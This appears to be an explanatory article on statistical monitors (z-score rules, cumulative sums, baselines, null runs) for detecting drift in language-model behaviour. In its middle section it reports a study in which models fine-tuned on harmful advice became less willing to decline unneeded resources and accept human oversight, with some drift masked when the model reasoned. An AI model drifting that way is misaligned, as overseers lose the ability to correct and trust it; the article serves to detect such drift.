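# Change-point and anomaly detectors for monitoring drift in language model behaviour

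## From model answers to a series that can be watched

Behavioural drift is a change over time in how a language model answers the same questions while the model's name stays the same. Most developers reach a large model through an API, an interface that lets their software send text and receive an answer. They choose the model by name, but the name doesn't determine everything that affects the answer. People who depend on steady behaviour, such as developers, researchers who want to repeat an experiment and regulators who assessed the model once, can put a fixed set of questions or tasks, called probes, to the model at regular intervals, score the answers and watch the scores for changes. The statistical methods for detecting such changes are much older than language models. E. S. Page published one of the best-known, the cumulative sum, in a 1954 paper on continuous inspection.

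Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) carried out a large exercise of this kind in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. Newer models have since replaced the ones they studied, but the data still illustrate the problems an analyst faces. From 23 July to 12 November 2024, the researchers put more than 12,000 queries, built from 573 handwritten questions, to 12 models almost every day. For most of the models they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero. They then turned each answer into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and measured its distance from the average embedding for that model and question over the whole period. They averaged these distances over a group of questions to get one number per day.

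Three steps stood out from the day-to-day variation, on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October step occurred because the researchers queried GPT-4o by its general name, which switched from the May 2024 checkpoint (saved version) to the August 2024 one between 2 and 3 October. As expected, the step appears only in GPT-4o's plots.

The step on 3 September is harder to explain. It appears in several GPT and Claude models but not in Gemini 1.0 Pro, and it is prominent in questions about predictions and exit polls but not in questions about the election process. The wording changed only slightly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, began to open its refusals to predict the vote with an apology. Cen and colleagues could not match the step to any known update, and they had queried Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a fixed, dated checkpoint, which should not change. According to a footnote, the version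 name of the Perplexity model in the study also changed on 3 September, but Cen and colleagues draw no link. The step appeared on one day in models from two companies, including a fixed checkpoint, so it might as easily have come from the researchers' querying software as from the models. This is a guess from the pattern, as they give no cause.

### What can change behind a name

The obvious cause of drift is a change in the model's weights. A provider may train the model further or quantize it, which means storing its parameters at lower precision so that it costs less to run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a case in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

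Changes in how a model is served can also degrade its answers, even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces several weeks of degraded answers to infrastructure bugs. One of these, from 5 August 2025, sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The small initial share helps explain why the bug was so hard to catch in its first weeks. If a misrouted request passed a test 20 percentage points less often than a normal one (an invented figure), the bug would have lowered the overall pass rate by 0.16 points at first and by 3.2 points at its worst. Anthropic concedes that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and could not easily tell the early complaints from normal variation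 in user feedback.

Safety filters can also change which model answers a probe. Claude Fable 5 works with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request. When a biology classifier fires, the request goes to a different model, Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic's support pages date an update of the biology classifier to 6 August 2026, so one model could have answered a virology probe before that date and another after it, both under the name Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting. It gives the fallback model as Opus 4.8, so the substitute seems to have changed as well. Whoever runs the probes can log some of these cases. When a classifier declines a request on the API, the response includes a field that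 marks it as a refusal and gives the policy area, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's text, can shift behaviour by itself. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, count three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt, because of rogue employees or a bad update. Anthropic made a milder mistake in April 2026, when it added a line to the system prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, that told the model to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no regression, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and the company withdrew the line four days after shipping it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code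 quality reports* describes two more changes from the same spring: a lower default for reasoning effort, and a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from a session. None of the three affected the API, so daily probes through the API would have missed them all, even though users of the product were right to complain. Probes have to run through the same product as the users whose experience matters.

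It is hard to say how often such changes happen. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of tracking. The changes are unconfirmed because the researchers had no ground truth and the two providers that replied to their questions would not give details, though one, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The method also detects shifts in the probabilities of a single output token (a word or part of one), which may not matter to people reading the answers.

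Live traffic mixes changes in the model with changes in what users type. Suppose a model refuses 1% of ordinary requests and 30% of sensitive ones, and sensitive requests make up 10% of traffic. The overall refusal rate is 3.9%. If the sensitive share doubles to 20%, the rate rises to 6.8% even though the model has not changed. Fixed probes remove this problem because the mix of requests stays the same.

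A subtler problem remains, because the right answer to a fixed question may depend on the date. Cen and colleagues dealt with this by sorting their questions into two types. Answers to the first type, such as a candidate's voting record before 2024, should stay the same whatever happens in the campaign. Answers to the second type may change with the news, at least for a model with web search. A change in answers to the first type therefore suggests that the system changed, while a change only in answers to the second could be due to the campaign.

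Random variation does not count as drift here either, although the word is sometimes used for it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) applies the term to differences between repeated runs of one model, up to thirty per prompt. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove these differences. The election-season series varied at temperature zero even in models without internet access, more in Gemini 1.0 Pro than in Claude 3 Haiku, and the researchers could not explain why. A monitor has to distinguish real changes from this noise.

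### Scores, a statistic and a threshold

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, puts the whole arrangement in a compact form. The article is an invited discussion piece with no experiments in it, but the formulation is useful. Each completed interaction consists of a prompt, a response and any feedback that follows, and the analyst defines a score Z that reduces it to one number: how reliable the answer was, say, or whether it was safe. The monitor is then a stopping rule:

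τ = the first time t at which W(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b

Here W is a statistic that the analyst computes from the scores so far, b is a threshold, and τ is the time of the alarm. The analyst sets b so that alarms are rare while the system stays in its reference regime. In the simplest model, the scores follow one distribution up to an unknown moment and another afterwards. Xie cautions that this may be too simple for language models, whose successive scores can depend on one another and whose behaviour may keep shifting after the first change.

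With fixed probes, each round of questions yields one score. Suppose an analyst sends 500 probes every morning and records the percentage refused. If the model refuses 30 on the first day, 27 on the second and 34 on the third, the score series begins 6.0%, 5.4%, 6.8%. Suppose also that the baseline, the stretch of the series that represents normal behaviour, has a mean of 6%, and that sigma, the standard deviation of the scores while the model stays the same, is one percentage point.

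The three main kinds of detector use these numbers differently. A point-anomaly detector tests whether a single reading is unusual. A cumulative-sum detector tests whether small departures from the expected level have added up to more than chance would produce. A change-point detector estimates when the level changed.

### Four shapes of departure

A plot of the refusal rate might have one dot per day, a horizontal line at 6%, and nearly all the dots between 4% and 8%.

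A spike is one dot far off the line with ordinary dots on both sides, as in 6, 6, 11, 6. Many things can cause one, such as a server fault or a bad batch of grades.

In a step, or level shift, the series moves to a new level and stays there. From day 40, the dots scatter around 7.5% instead of 6%. The shift is only one and a half sigma, so the dots before and after it overlap, and most individual readings look unremarkable.

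A slow slope is called a ramp. If the rate rises by 0.05 points a day, it reaches 9% after 60 days. That is a large change, but each day's rise is a twentieth of sigma, too small to see.

In a change of spread, the dots stay centred on 6% but the band around it widens, perhaps to between 2% and 10%, so the monthly average still looks normal. This could happen if only some rounds of probes landed on a faulty group of servers.

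Cen and colleagues found both gradual drifts and abrupt shifts in the same dataset. Each of the Claude Code changes of spring 2026 would have appeared as a step in one direction, then a step back once Anthropic reversed it. The lower reasoning effort lasted 34 days, the deletion bug 15, and the prompt line four. An analyst who probed weekly would have seen the prompt line's effect as a one-point spike or missed it entirely. The first two changes also overlapped in time, and the three affected different parts of the traffic, which is why their combined effect, in Anthropic's account, looked like broad and inconsistent degradation.

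### False alarms, delay and hindsight

A false alarm is an alarm that goes off when the model has not changed, even if the series has. For example, if the step of 3 September 2024 came from the querying software, an alarm on that day would be false.

Average run length is the mean number of readings until a detector alarms. If the model hasn't changed, every alarm is false, so a long average run length means false alarms are rare. For example, a detector with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each reading has an average run length of 100 readings, or a little over three months of daily probes. It still has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in the first 30 days.

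Detection delay is the number of readings between a real change and the alarm. If the model changes just after one reading and the alarm comes on the seventh reading after that, the delay is seven, which is a week with daily probes and seven weeks with weekly probes.

Raising the threshold b increases the run length, making false alarms rarer, but it also increases the delay before a real alarm. The same trade-off appears wherever people use these methods on language models, including within a single answer. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies a cumulative sum to the steps of a model's reasoning, with a threshold that trades speed against robustness to false alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measures delay as the number of tokens that reach the user between the moment a model starts making things up and the alarm.

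Chauvin and colleagues (2026) use a simpler framing that leaves out time. They treat change detection as a single hypothesis test between two moments, with "the model has not changed" as the null hypothesis, and try to minimise the sum of the probabilities of a false positive and a missed change. This is natural for a single comparison, but a daily monitor makes 365 comparisons a year, and a false-positive rate per comparison means little without knowing how many will be made. Run length is measured in readings, so it accounts for repeated testing.

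All of this describes online use, where readings arrive one at a time and the analyst must decide after each whether to raise an alarm. Retrospective use divides a finished record into stretches. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) does this with data from training. Its series is the gap between the scores that successive checkpoints of a model give to good and bad sentences, and the aim is to find the checkpoint at which the gap opens. The algorithm looks for the dividing points that give the lowest total error when a simple model is fitted to each stretch, and it can add a penalty for every extra stretch to avoid dividing the record too finely.

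A change is much easier to date in hindsight, because the readings after it are as useful for dating it as the readings before it. The election study worked with a finished record. An analyst watching the same series live on 3 September 2024 would have seen one odd reading from several models and could not have known whether it was a spike or the start of a step. By 12 November, ten more weeks of readings were available to settle that question, but it was too late to rerun the probes on the day of the change.

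## Choosing the probes, the noise estimate and the baseline

The probe set limits what any detector can find later, because an analyst can rerun a detector on old scores but can't ask last month's model a new question. A detector also needs estimates of the mean and spread of the scores when nothing has changed, and an error in either estimate affects every later alarm.

### One series per behaviour

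Averaging all the behaviours into one score works well when they move together, as they might if a provider starts serving the model at lower precision, but it can hide a shift in only one of them. Suppose a monitor tracks seven behaviours, each with the same independent noise, sigma. Their average has noise of sigma/√7. If one behaviour shifts by three sigma, the average moves by 3/7 of a sigma, which is only 1.1 times its own noise, so a shift that would be obvious in that behaviour's own series is very hard to see in the average. If all seven shift by one sigma, however, the average moves by 2.6 times its noise, so it is worth keeping as an extra series. Each added series does increase the chance of a false alarm.

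Kaplan saw this dilution in a preliminary run for his drift study. He asked an open model that he had fine-tuned on harmful medical advice 282 questions covering seven dimensions of behaviour. The overall share of "aligned" answers (those that match the intended behaviour) changed by -2.6 percentage points, with an interval from -8.2 to +2.4, so the change could have been chance. But the score for turning down unneeded resources fell by about 18 points, and the score for accepting human oversight fell by about 16, though the second fall was borderline. The small size of the run was part of the reason the overall score did not clearly show these falls. With an interval that wide, it could reliably show only a fall of at least seven or eight points, and the two falls averaged over seven dimensions come to about five.

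### Kaplan's calibrated test

For the main study, Kaplan wrote new questions on the two dimensions that had shifted. He had picked those dimensions because their effects looked large, and reusing the same questions would have preserved the part of those effects that was due to chance. With the new questions, the estimate for self-interest fell from 18 points to 12.

The basic unit of the test is a stem, a single question about how the model would behave, such as whether it would accept being stopped by its operator. A separate model wrote six paraphrases of each stem and also served as the classifier, which labelled every answer. There were 30 stems on self-interest (whether the model declines resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't need), 30 on oversight, and 35 single harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Paraphrases of one question tend to get similar answers,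 so Kaplan counted stems, not paraphrases, as independent evidence. In his data this correlation multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three.

He tested two open models. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it replies, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct replies directly. To create drift of known strength, he fine-tuned both on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He used the version of each model trained only on correct answers as the baseline, because fine-tuning can change a model whatever the content. With reasoning off, Qwen's refusal rate for harmful requests was 31 points lower in this version than in the original model, while its self-interest score was 5 points higher. The rise in self-interest is marginal and disappears under stricter scoring, but the two results show how differently two behaviours can change in one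 model.

Every version answered every probe twice. A version's two sets of answers can differ only by chance, so the true difference between their scores is zero even if the classifier is biased. Kaplan calls this comparison a null test. Over 40 combinations of model version and setting, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40, the number expected by chance.

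Kaplan then calculated the smallest drift that the test would catch 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. This is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the 80% detection rate. On self-interest, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. The difference comes mostly from the starting scores. A yes-or-no answer with probability p has variance p(1−p), which is 0.05 at the 95% scored by Qwen with reasoning on and 0.23 at Llama's 63%. A score near the top is therefore less noisy, but it leaves almost no room to register an improvement. For the harmful requests, which had only 35 questions, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many stems.

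The table gives the change in the self-interest score, in percentage points, relative to the correct-advice version.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | -4.7 | not trained |
| 50% | -0.9 | -15.0 | not trained |
| 75% | -1.2 | -30.4 | -18.6 |
| 90% | -8.7 | -36.1 | -26.5 |
| 100% | -12.1 | -42.9 | -30.6 |

Qwen looks unaffected with reasoning on until 90% of the training answers are harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights show drift that increases with the share of harmful answers, although the drift at 25% is within the noise. Kaplan also measured the model's internal activations. At 75% harmful, the reading for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value in the model trained only on harmful answers, so training had changed the model even where its answers looked normal.

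In a separate run at 75% harmful, letting the model reason for only 256 tokens hid most of the drift, reducing the measured change from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler seemed to hide some of it too, though that result is less certain. Misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer made up under 2% of replies, so the model does not appear to have reached a bad aim in its reasoning and then concealed it. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning lets the original safety training take effect again. His experiments don't show which explanation is right.

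For a reasoning model, a monitor needs one series with reasoning on and one with it off, or at the lowest setting the provider allows. The analyst should also fix and record the reasoning budget. Otherwise, a cut in the default effort, like the one in Claude Code in spring 2026, could expose drift that had been in the weights for months, and the date of the alarm would lead the analyst to the wrong cause.

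It is unclear how far the result extends. Both models are small, Kaplan introduced the drift deliberately, and most doses had only one training run. The comparisons with reasoning on also used different server instances, and readings of the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between instances. Kaplan did not test closed models or providers' own updates.

### How much an unchanged model varies

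Suppose a model passes 60% of 50 coding tasks. The binomial formula for the standard error, √(p(1−p)/n), gives √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or 6.9 percentage points. If the analyst runs the tasks every day and averages a week of scores, the error falls by a factor of √7, to 2.6 points. By this calculation, a one-day drop from 60% to 50% is within normal noise, and a weekly average has to move by about five points to stand out.

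This formula overstates the noise for a monitor, which reruns the same 50 tasks each day. The formula assumes that each day's tasks are freshly drawn from a large pool, so some days would have harder tasks than others. Suppose the model always passes 25 of the 50 tasks, always fails 15, and passes each of the other 10 half the time. The mean is still 60%, but only those 10 results can vary from day to day. The standard deviation is √(10 × 0.25)/50, or 3.2 points, for the daily score and 1.2 points for the weekly average.

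Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers to a given question. Rerunning the same questions reveals only prediction noise. In Wang's data, the pass probabilities of individual questions roughly follow a U-shaped Beta(p, 1−p) distribution, in which the model gets most questions nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Under that distribution, prediction noise is exactly half of the total variance, so sigma in the 50-task example would be 6.9/√2, or 4.9 points. The split varies with temperature. On the code benchmark CRUXEval, data noise was larger than prediction noise at a temperature of 0.2, but smaller at 0.8.

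Wang objects to using prediction noise alone when comparing models' abilities, because another equally good set of questions might give a different result. For a drift monitor, prediction noise alone is the right estimate if the claim is only that the model changed on these tasks. To claim that the model got worse at coding in general, an analyst also has to allow for the choice of tasks. Kaplan does this by resampling whole stems when calculating his intervals.

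Run-to-run noise can be considerable even on large test sets. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The single-run pass rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. For comparison, the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points for 500 tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis on the same benchmark in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. Halving the effect quadruples the runs needed because noise in the average falls with the square root of the number of runs.

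An inconsistent judge adds noise, but it added little in the cases Kaplan measured in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026). In that earlier study, a judge model graded answers on a seven-point scale. When it graded the same answer twice, the two grades matched 86% of the time and never differed by more than one point. This inconsistency accounted for 8% of the variance of a comparison. In the drift study, the classifier accounted for between 2% and 16%. An analyst should usually spend money on more questions before spending it on a better judge.

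Asking more questions doesn't reduce noise from conditions that affect all of them at once. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, in which scores on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by six points between the least and most generous of six server configurations. Moderate increases in resources mainly prevented spurious failures, while larger increases helped the agents solve more problems.

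If server conditions vary from day to day, they shift the scores on all of a day's tasks in the same direction. Suppose this shift has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the model's own variation contributes the 3.2 points of the 50-task example. Variances add, so the total standard deviation is √(3.2² + 3²), or 4.4 points. Running ten times as many tasks of the same kind would cut the model's contribution to 1.0 points, but the total would still be 3.2 points.

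### Measuring the noise with null runs

Predicting all these contributions is hard, so it is better to measure them together with a null run, which is a run of the whole monitor, from the first query to the final score, on a model known not to have changed. The safest choice is an open-weight model that the analyst hosts, with its files and settings fixed. For a model behind an API, the nearest substitute is several runs in quick succession on a dated checkpoint, though these runs can't measure how much scores vary between days.

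Two runs are enough for a rough estimate of sigma. A probe with pass probability q gives different results on two runs with probability 2q(1−q), which is twice the variance of its result. So if two runs of N pass-or-fail probes differ on a share d of the probes, the variance of one run's score is about d/(2N). In Kaplan's earlier study, the unmodified model was sampled twice at a temperature of 0.7 on 40 hard maths and programming problems, and gave the same result both times on only 31. Here d is 9/40, so the estimated sigma for the pass rate on those problems is √(0.225/80), or 5.3 percentage points.

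With more runs, the analyst can calculate the variance of each probe's results across the runs, average it over the probes and divide by N. This is far more precise than taking the variance of the runs' total scores. In a simulation Wang describes, with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions. The probe-level estimate works only if the probes err independently, and a slow server breaks that assumption. It is worth calculating both estimates, because if the daily totals vary clearly more than the probe-level estimate predicts, something is affecting many probes together.

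Suppose ten daily null runs on the 50 tasks give pass rates of 64, 66, 60, 56, 54, 58, 62, 64, 60 and 56%. The mean is 60%. The squared deviations add up to 144, and dividing by 9 (one less than the number of runs) gives a variance of 16 and a sigma of 4.0 points. The question-level estimate was 3.2 points, a variance of about 10. The remaining variance of about 6 suggests a shared daily component with a sigma of about √6, or 2.4 points.

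The same deviations (+4, +6, 0, −4, −6, −2, +2, +4, 0 and −4) can be used to estimate the autocorrelation, which measures how strongly neighbouring readings tend to deviate in the same direction. Multiplying each deviation by the next and adding the products gives 64. Dividing by 144, the sum of the squared deviations, gives 0.44. Independent days would give a value near zero. Here high readings tend to follow high readings, so a week of readings contains less information than seven independent days would. Dividing sigma by √7 gives a standard error of 1.5 points for the weekly average, but if the correlation fades by the same factor with each further day, the standard error is about 2.2. Positive autocorrelation can also make false alarms more frequent than they would be with independent readings.

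Ten runs are too few to estimate sigma or the autocorrelation precisely. The relative error of sigma is roughly 1/√(2(n−1)), which is 24% for ten runs and 9% for sixty. The standard error of the autocorrelation is roughly 1/√n when the readings are independent, which is 0.32 for ten runs and 0.13 for sixty. The 0.44 and the gap between 4.0 and 3.2 could therefore both be due to chance.

Null runs can also expose faults in the monitor's own software. In the earlier study, Kaplan included a speculative decoding condition, in which a small model drafts text and the full model accepts or replaces each token. Under the standard acceptance rule, the answers have the same distribution as the full model's, so any measured difference beyond chance points to a fault in the software. During development, this check revealed two defects that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality. In the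 final results, the difference was consistent with zero for Qwen, but for Llama it was -0.14 on the seven-point scale, with an interval that just excluded zero. Even a condition that is null in theory can therefore appear to differ from the full model.

Someone who monitors an API model can use the same idea by also sending the probes through the same software to a self-hosted model every day. A step in both series would suggest a change in the software or the judge. A control like this would have helped to explain the step of 3 September 2024 in the election study, which remains unexplained.

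### Fixed or rolling baseline

A fixed baseline keeps the mean and standard deviation calculated from an opening stretch of the series, while a rolling baseline recalculates both from the latest w readings. With either, the simplest monitor sets limits at the mean plus or minus k standard deviations and raises an alarm when a reading falls outside them.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, compared the two on a simulated system of five agents. Each agent was a language model with a store of questions and answers, which it updated by asking the other agents. The answers to ten of the 50 questions changed from time to time, so the agents had to keep learning. Agents whose memory didn't favour recent information fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten questions, which is roughly chance.

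The monitor compared the agents' answers across time and summarized the whole system at each step as one number. Helm and colleagues first set fixed limits using steps 100 to 300. The series then drifted below the lower limit and set off repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning. When the limits were calculated from the latest 200 steps instead, the series stayed mostly within them. As built, the monitor uses later data to calculate the number for each step, so this comparison is useful for choosing a baseline but doesn't show that the monitor works live.

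If the level steps to a new value and stays there, rolling limits based on the last 200 readings can flag the change only during the next 200. After that, the window contains only readings from the new level, and alarms are no more likely than before the step. Rolling limits can also adjust to slow harmful change and fail to flag it.

A rolling reference can lose sensitivity to gradual drift, as a simulation in *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) shows. The simulated agent chose among six tools, and from step 50 its choices shifted gradually from mostly safe tools to mostly riskier ones. One detector compared the agent's recent choices with the agent's own history using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The score peaked at 0.388 at step 261 and fell to 0.270 by the end of the run at step 299, although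 the agent was still moving away from its original behaviour. Fernandez attributes the fall to the reference, which had come to include more and more of the new behaviour.

A second detector used a frozen record of the first 50 steps, and its score was still rising in a 1,000-step repeat. This doesn't show that the frozen reference detects drift better, because the two scores use different formulas and the rolling score still ended higher in two of the three scenarios. The comparison also uses only one random seed, in a simulation by a single author from a company, TraslaIA.

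A fixed baseline suits fixed probes with stable answers. If the model hasn't changed, the mean score should stay about the same, so any lasting shift needs an explanation. A rolling baseline makes more sense for questions whose correct answers change with current events, or for a product that its owner updates every week. An analyst can run both on the same scores without sending more queries.

A fixed baseline needs enough readings, because its mean is only an estimate. With a sigma of 4 points and 16 independent readings, the mean has a standard error of one point, and any error in it shifts every later comparison in the same direction. Kaplan saw a similar effect in a pilot for his earlier study, which compared every modified version with a single reference answer per prompt. About half the variance of a version's score was common to all the versions, because a weak reference answer made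 them all look better. With the average of two reference answers, the shared part fell to 12%.

### Records, restarts and missing answers

OpenAI found design and contamination problems in SWE-bench Verified and encouraged others to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. An analyst who switched test sets in the middle of a series would see a step in the scores that day, even if the model had not changed. The record for each reading should therefore include the probes' version number, and any change to the probes should start a new baseline.

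The same goes for the judge. In Kaplan's earlier study the main judge was Claude Sonnet 5. When Claude Opus 5 graded a sample of the same answers, the two largely agreed on which were better, but their grades differed by a constant 0.36 on the seven-point scale. Kaplan had set 0.3 as the smallest difference of practical interest, so changing the judge alone would have produced a step big enough to matter. A judge with a constant bias does little harm as long as it grades both sides of the comparison, because the bias cancels. But the comparison will still miss a change that affects only qualities the judge doesn't notice.

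Kaplan recommends keeping every reply so that a better scorer can grade it later. An analyst who changes judges can then have the new judge grade the old replies and rebuild the baseline without querying the model again. He also stores the model's reasoning, the reason each call ended, the token counts and the configuration. If the judge is itself a model behind an API, the analyst can check it for drift by having it regrade a fixed set of old replies at intervals.

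The share of probes without an answer is best plotted as its own series, next to the pass rate. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated its models o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. If a model passes 70% of the 477 and the analyst counts the other 23 as failures, the score drops to 66.8%. Leaving them out can also bias the score, because long, difficult tasks may be the most likely to time out. It is therefore better to compare pass rates only on probes that both rounds completed. Refusals belong in a third series, because a model that declines a task might have been able to do it.

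In one of Kaplan's experiments, the count of missing answers was the clearest sign of any change. He put 100 exchanges containing harmful medical advice before each probe in the conversation, written as if the unmodified Qwen had given the advice. Qwen's self-interest score stayed within one point of its score with correct advice in the same place. But it ran out of tokens before answering 55 of the 790 probes, compared with none when the advice was correct. If he had counted those as misaligned answers, he would have recorded a fall of nearly seven points across the whole set of probes.

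## Point-anomaly detectors: judging each reading alone

Once an analyst has a baseline mean and sigma, the simplest detector is the z-score rule. It expresses each new reading x as a distance from the mean in units of sigma:

z = (x − mean) / sigma

The rule raises an alarm when z is above L or below −L, where the analyst chooses L. Quality engineers call a plot of readings with these limits a Shewhart chart, after Walter Shewhart, who invented it at Bell Labs in the 1920s. The refusal series from earlier has a mean of 6% and a sigma of one percentage point. With L = 3, its limits are 3% and 9%, so a reading of 11% sets off an alarm and a reading of 8.5% does not.

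### Run lengths of the z-score rule

If readings are independent and normally distributed, each reading from an unchanged model has a 0.0027 probability of falling outside three-sigma limits. The average run length, meaning the average number of readings until a false alarm, is therefore 1/0.0027, or about 370. With daily probes, that is roughly one false alarm a year, and a 63% chance of at least one in any given year.

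If the refusal rate rises by one sigma, to 7%, and stays there, the upper limit of 9% is two sigma above the new mean. A reading then crosses the limit with probability 0.0228, so the average delay is 1/0.0228, or 44 readings. If the rate rises to 8% instead, the limit is one sigma away and the average delay is 6.3 readings. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives the same figures, along with 155 readings for a shift of half a sigma.

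The next table repeats the calculation for other values of L. Each entry is the average number of readings until an alarm.

| L | No change | Shift of 1 sigma | Shift of 2 sigma | Shift of 3 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 370 | 44 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 15,787 | 741 | 44 | 6.3 |

Manufacturers settled on a threshold of three standard deviations because false alarms are expensive and disruptive on a production line, as Maghsoodloo explains in teaching notes on quality control. Someone who can rerun a set of probes for a few dollars might reasonably choose a lower threshold.

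Detection delays vary widely around the averages. After a one-sigma shift, half of all alarms come within about 30 readings, but one in ten takes more than 100.

The rule is slow to detect small shifts because each decision uses only the current reading. In the textbook chapter's simulated example, the mean rises by about 1.3 sigma after the seventh reading. All eight later readings are above the old mean, which would happen by chance only once in 256 times, but none crosses a three-sigma limit, so the z-score rule raises no alarm. Engineers sometimes add the Western Electric rules, which also raise an alarm on patterns such as a long run of readings on one side of the mean. These shorten the delay but cause many more false alarms. A cumulative sum, which carries earlier readings forward, catches a one-sigma shift in about ten readings, with a false-alarm rate similar to that of the three-sigma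 rule alone.

The figure of 370 also depends on the readings being normally distributed. SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software, gives a run length of only 54.6 for strongly skewed readings on the same chart. The exponential distribution has the same skew as that example. Its probability of a reading more than three sigma above the mean is e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, which is about one reading in 55. Response times often have a similar shape, because they can't fall below zero but are occasionally very long.

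### Outliers in the baseline

Suppose ten baseline rounds give refusal rates of 4.6, 5.0, 5.4, 5.6, 6.0, 6.4, 6.6, 7.0, 7.4 and 16.0%, and a server fault caused the last one. Without that reading, the mean is 6.0% and sigma is 0.9 points. With it, the mean rises to 7.0% and sigma to 3.3 points, so the upper limit moves from 8.8% to 16.8%. A later reading of 12%, double the normal rate, then has a z-score of only 1.5.

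The faulty reading itself also escapes detection, with a z-score of 2.7. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) explains that an outlier pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation, both of which reduce its z-score. In a sample of n readings, no z-score calculated from the sample's own mean and standard deviation can exceed (n−1)/√n. For ten readings this limit is 2.85, so a three-sigma rule can't flag any of them, however extreme.

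The usual remedy is to replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The MAD is the median of the readings' distances from their median, ignoring sign. In the example, the median is 6.2% and the MAD is 0.8 points. Half of all normally distributed readings fall within 0.6745 sigma of the centre, so multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 (1/0.6745) estimates sigma. Here the estimate is 1.2 points and the upper limit is 9.8%, so both the 12% and the 16% readings are well above the limit.

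A single bad reading can distort the mean without limit, while the median can tolerate bad readings in up to half of the sample, according to *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017). For normally distributed readings, however, the median absolute deviation (MAD) needs about 2.7 times as much data as the standard deviation to estimate sigma equally well, so an analyst with only ten clean null runs is better off using the standard deviation.

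The factor 1.4826 is also specific to the normal distribution. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) reports more false positives on battery data with this factor than with one calculated for the data's distribution. The MAD can fail on scores that take few values. If more than half of the baseline readings are identical, the MAD is zero and any different reading sets off an alarm. This is likely with rare behaviours, where most rounds may contain no events.

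### Limits for rare behaviours

If a model complies with 1% of harmful requests and the analyst sends 200 such requests in each round, the expected number of compliant responses is 2, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 1.41. The three-sigma limits are −2.2 and 6.2, so a count of 7 or more sets off an alarm. A normal distribution would put 0.135% of readings above the upper limit, or one in 741. The binomial distribution puts 0.43% there, or one in 233, because counts of rare events have a long upper tail.

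It is easy to set the limit from the binomial distribution directly.

| Alarm at a count of | Chance per round at a 1% rate | Average run length at 1% | Average delay if the rate rises to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 0.43% | 233 | 9 |
| 8 or more | 0.10% | 988 | 20 |

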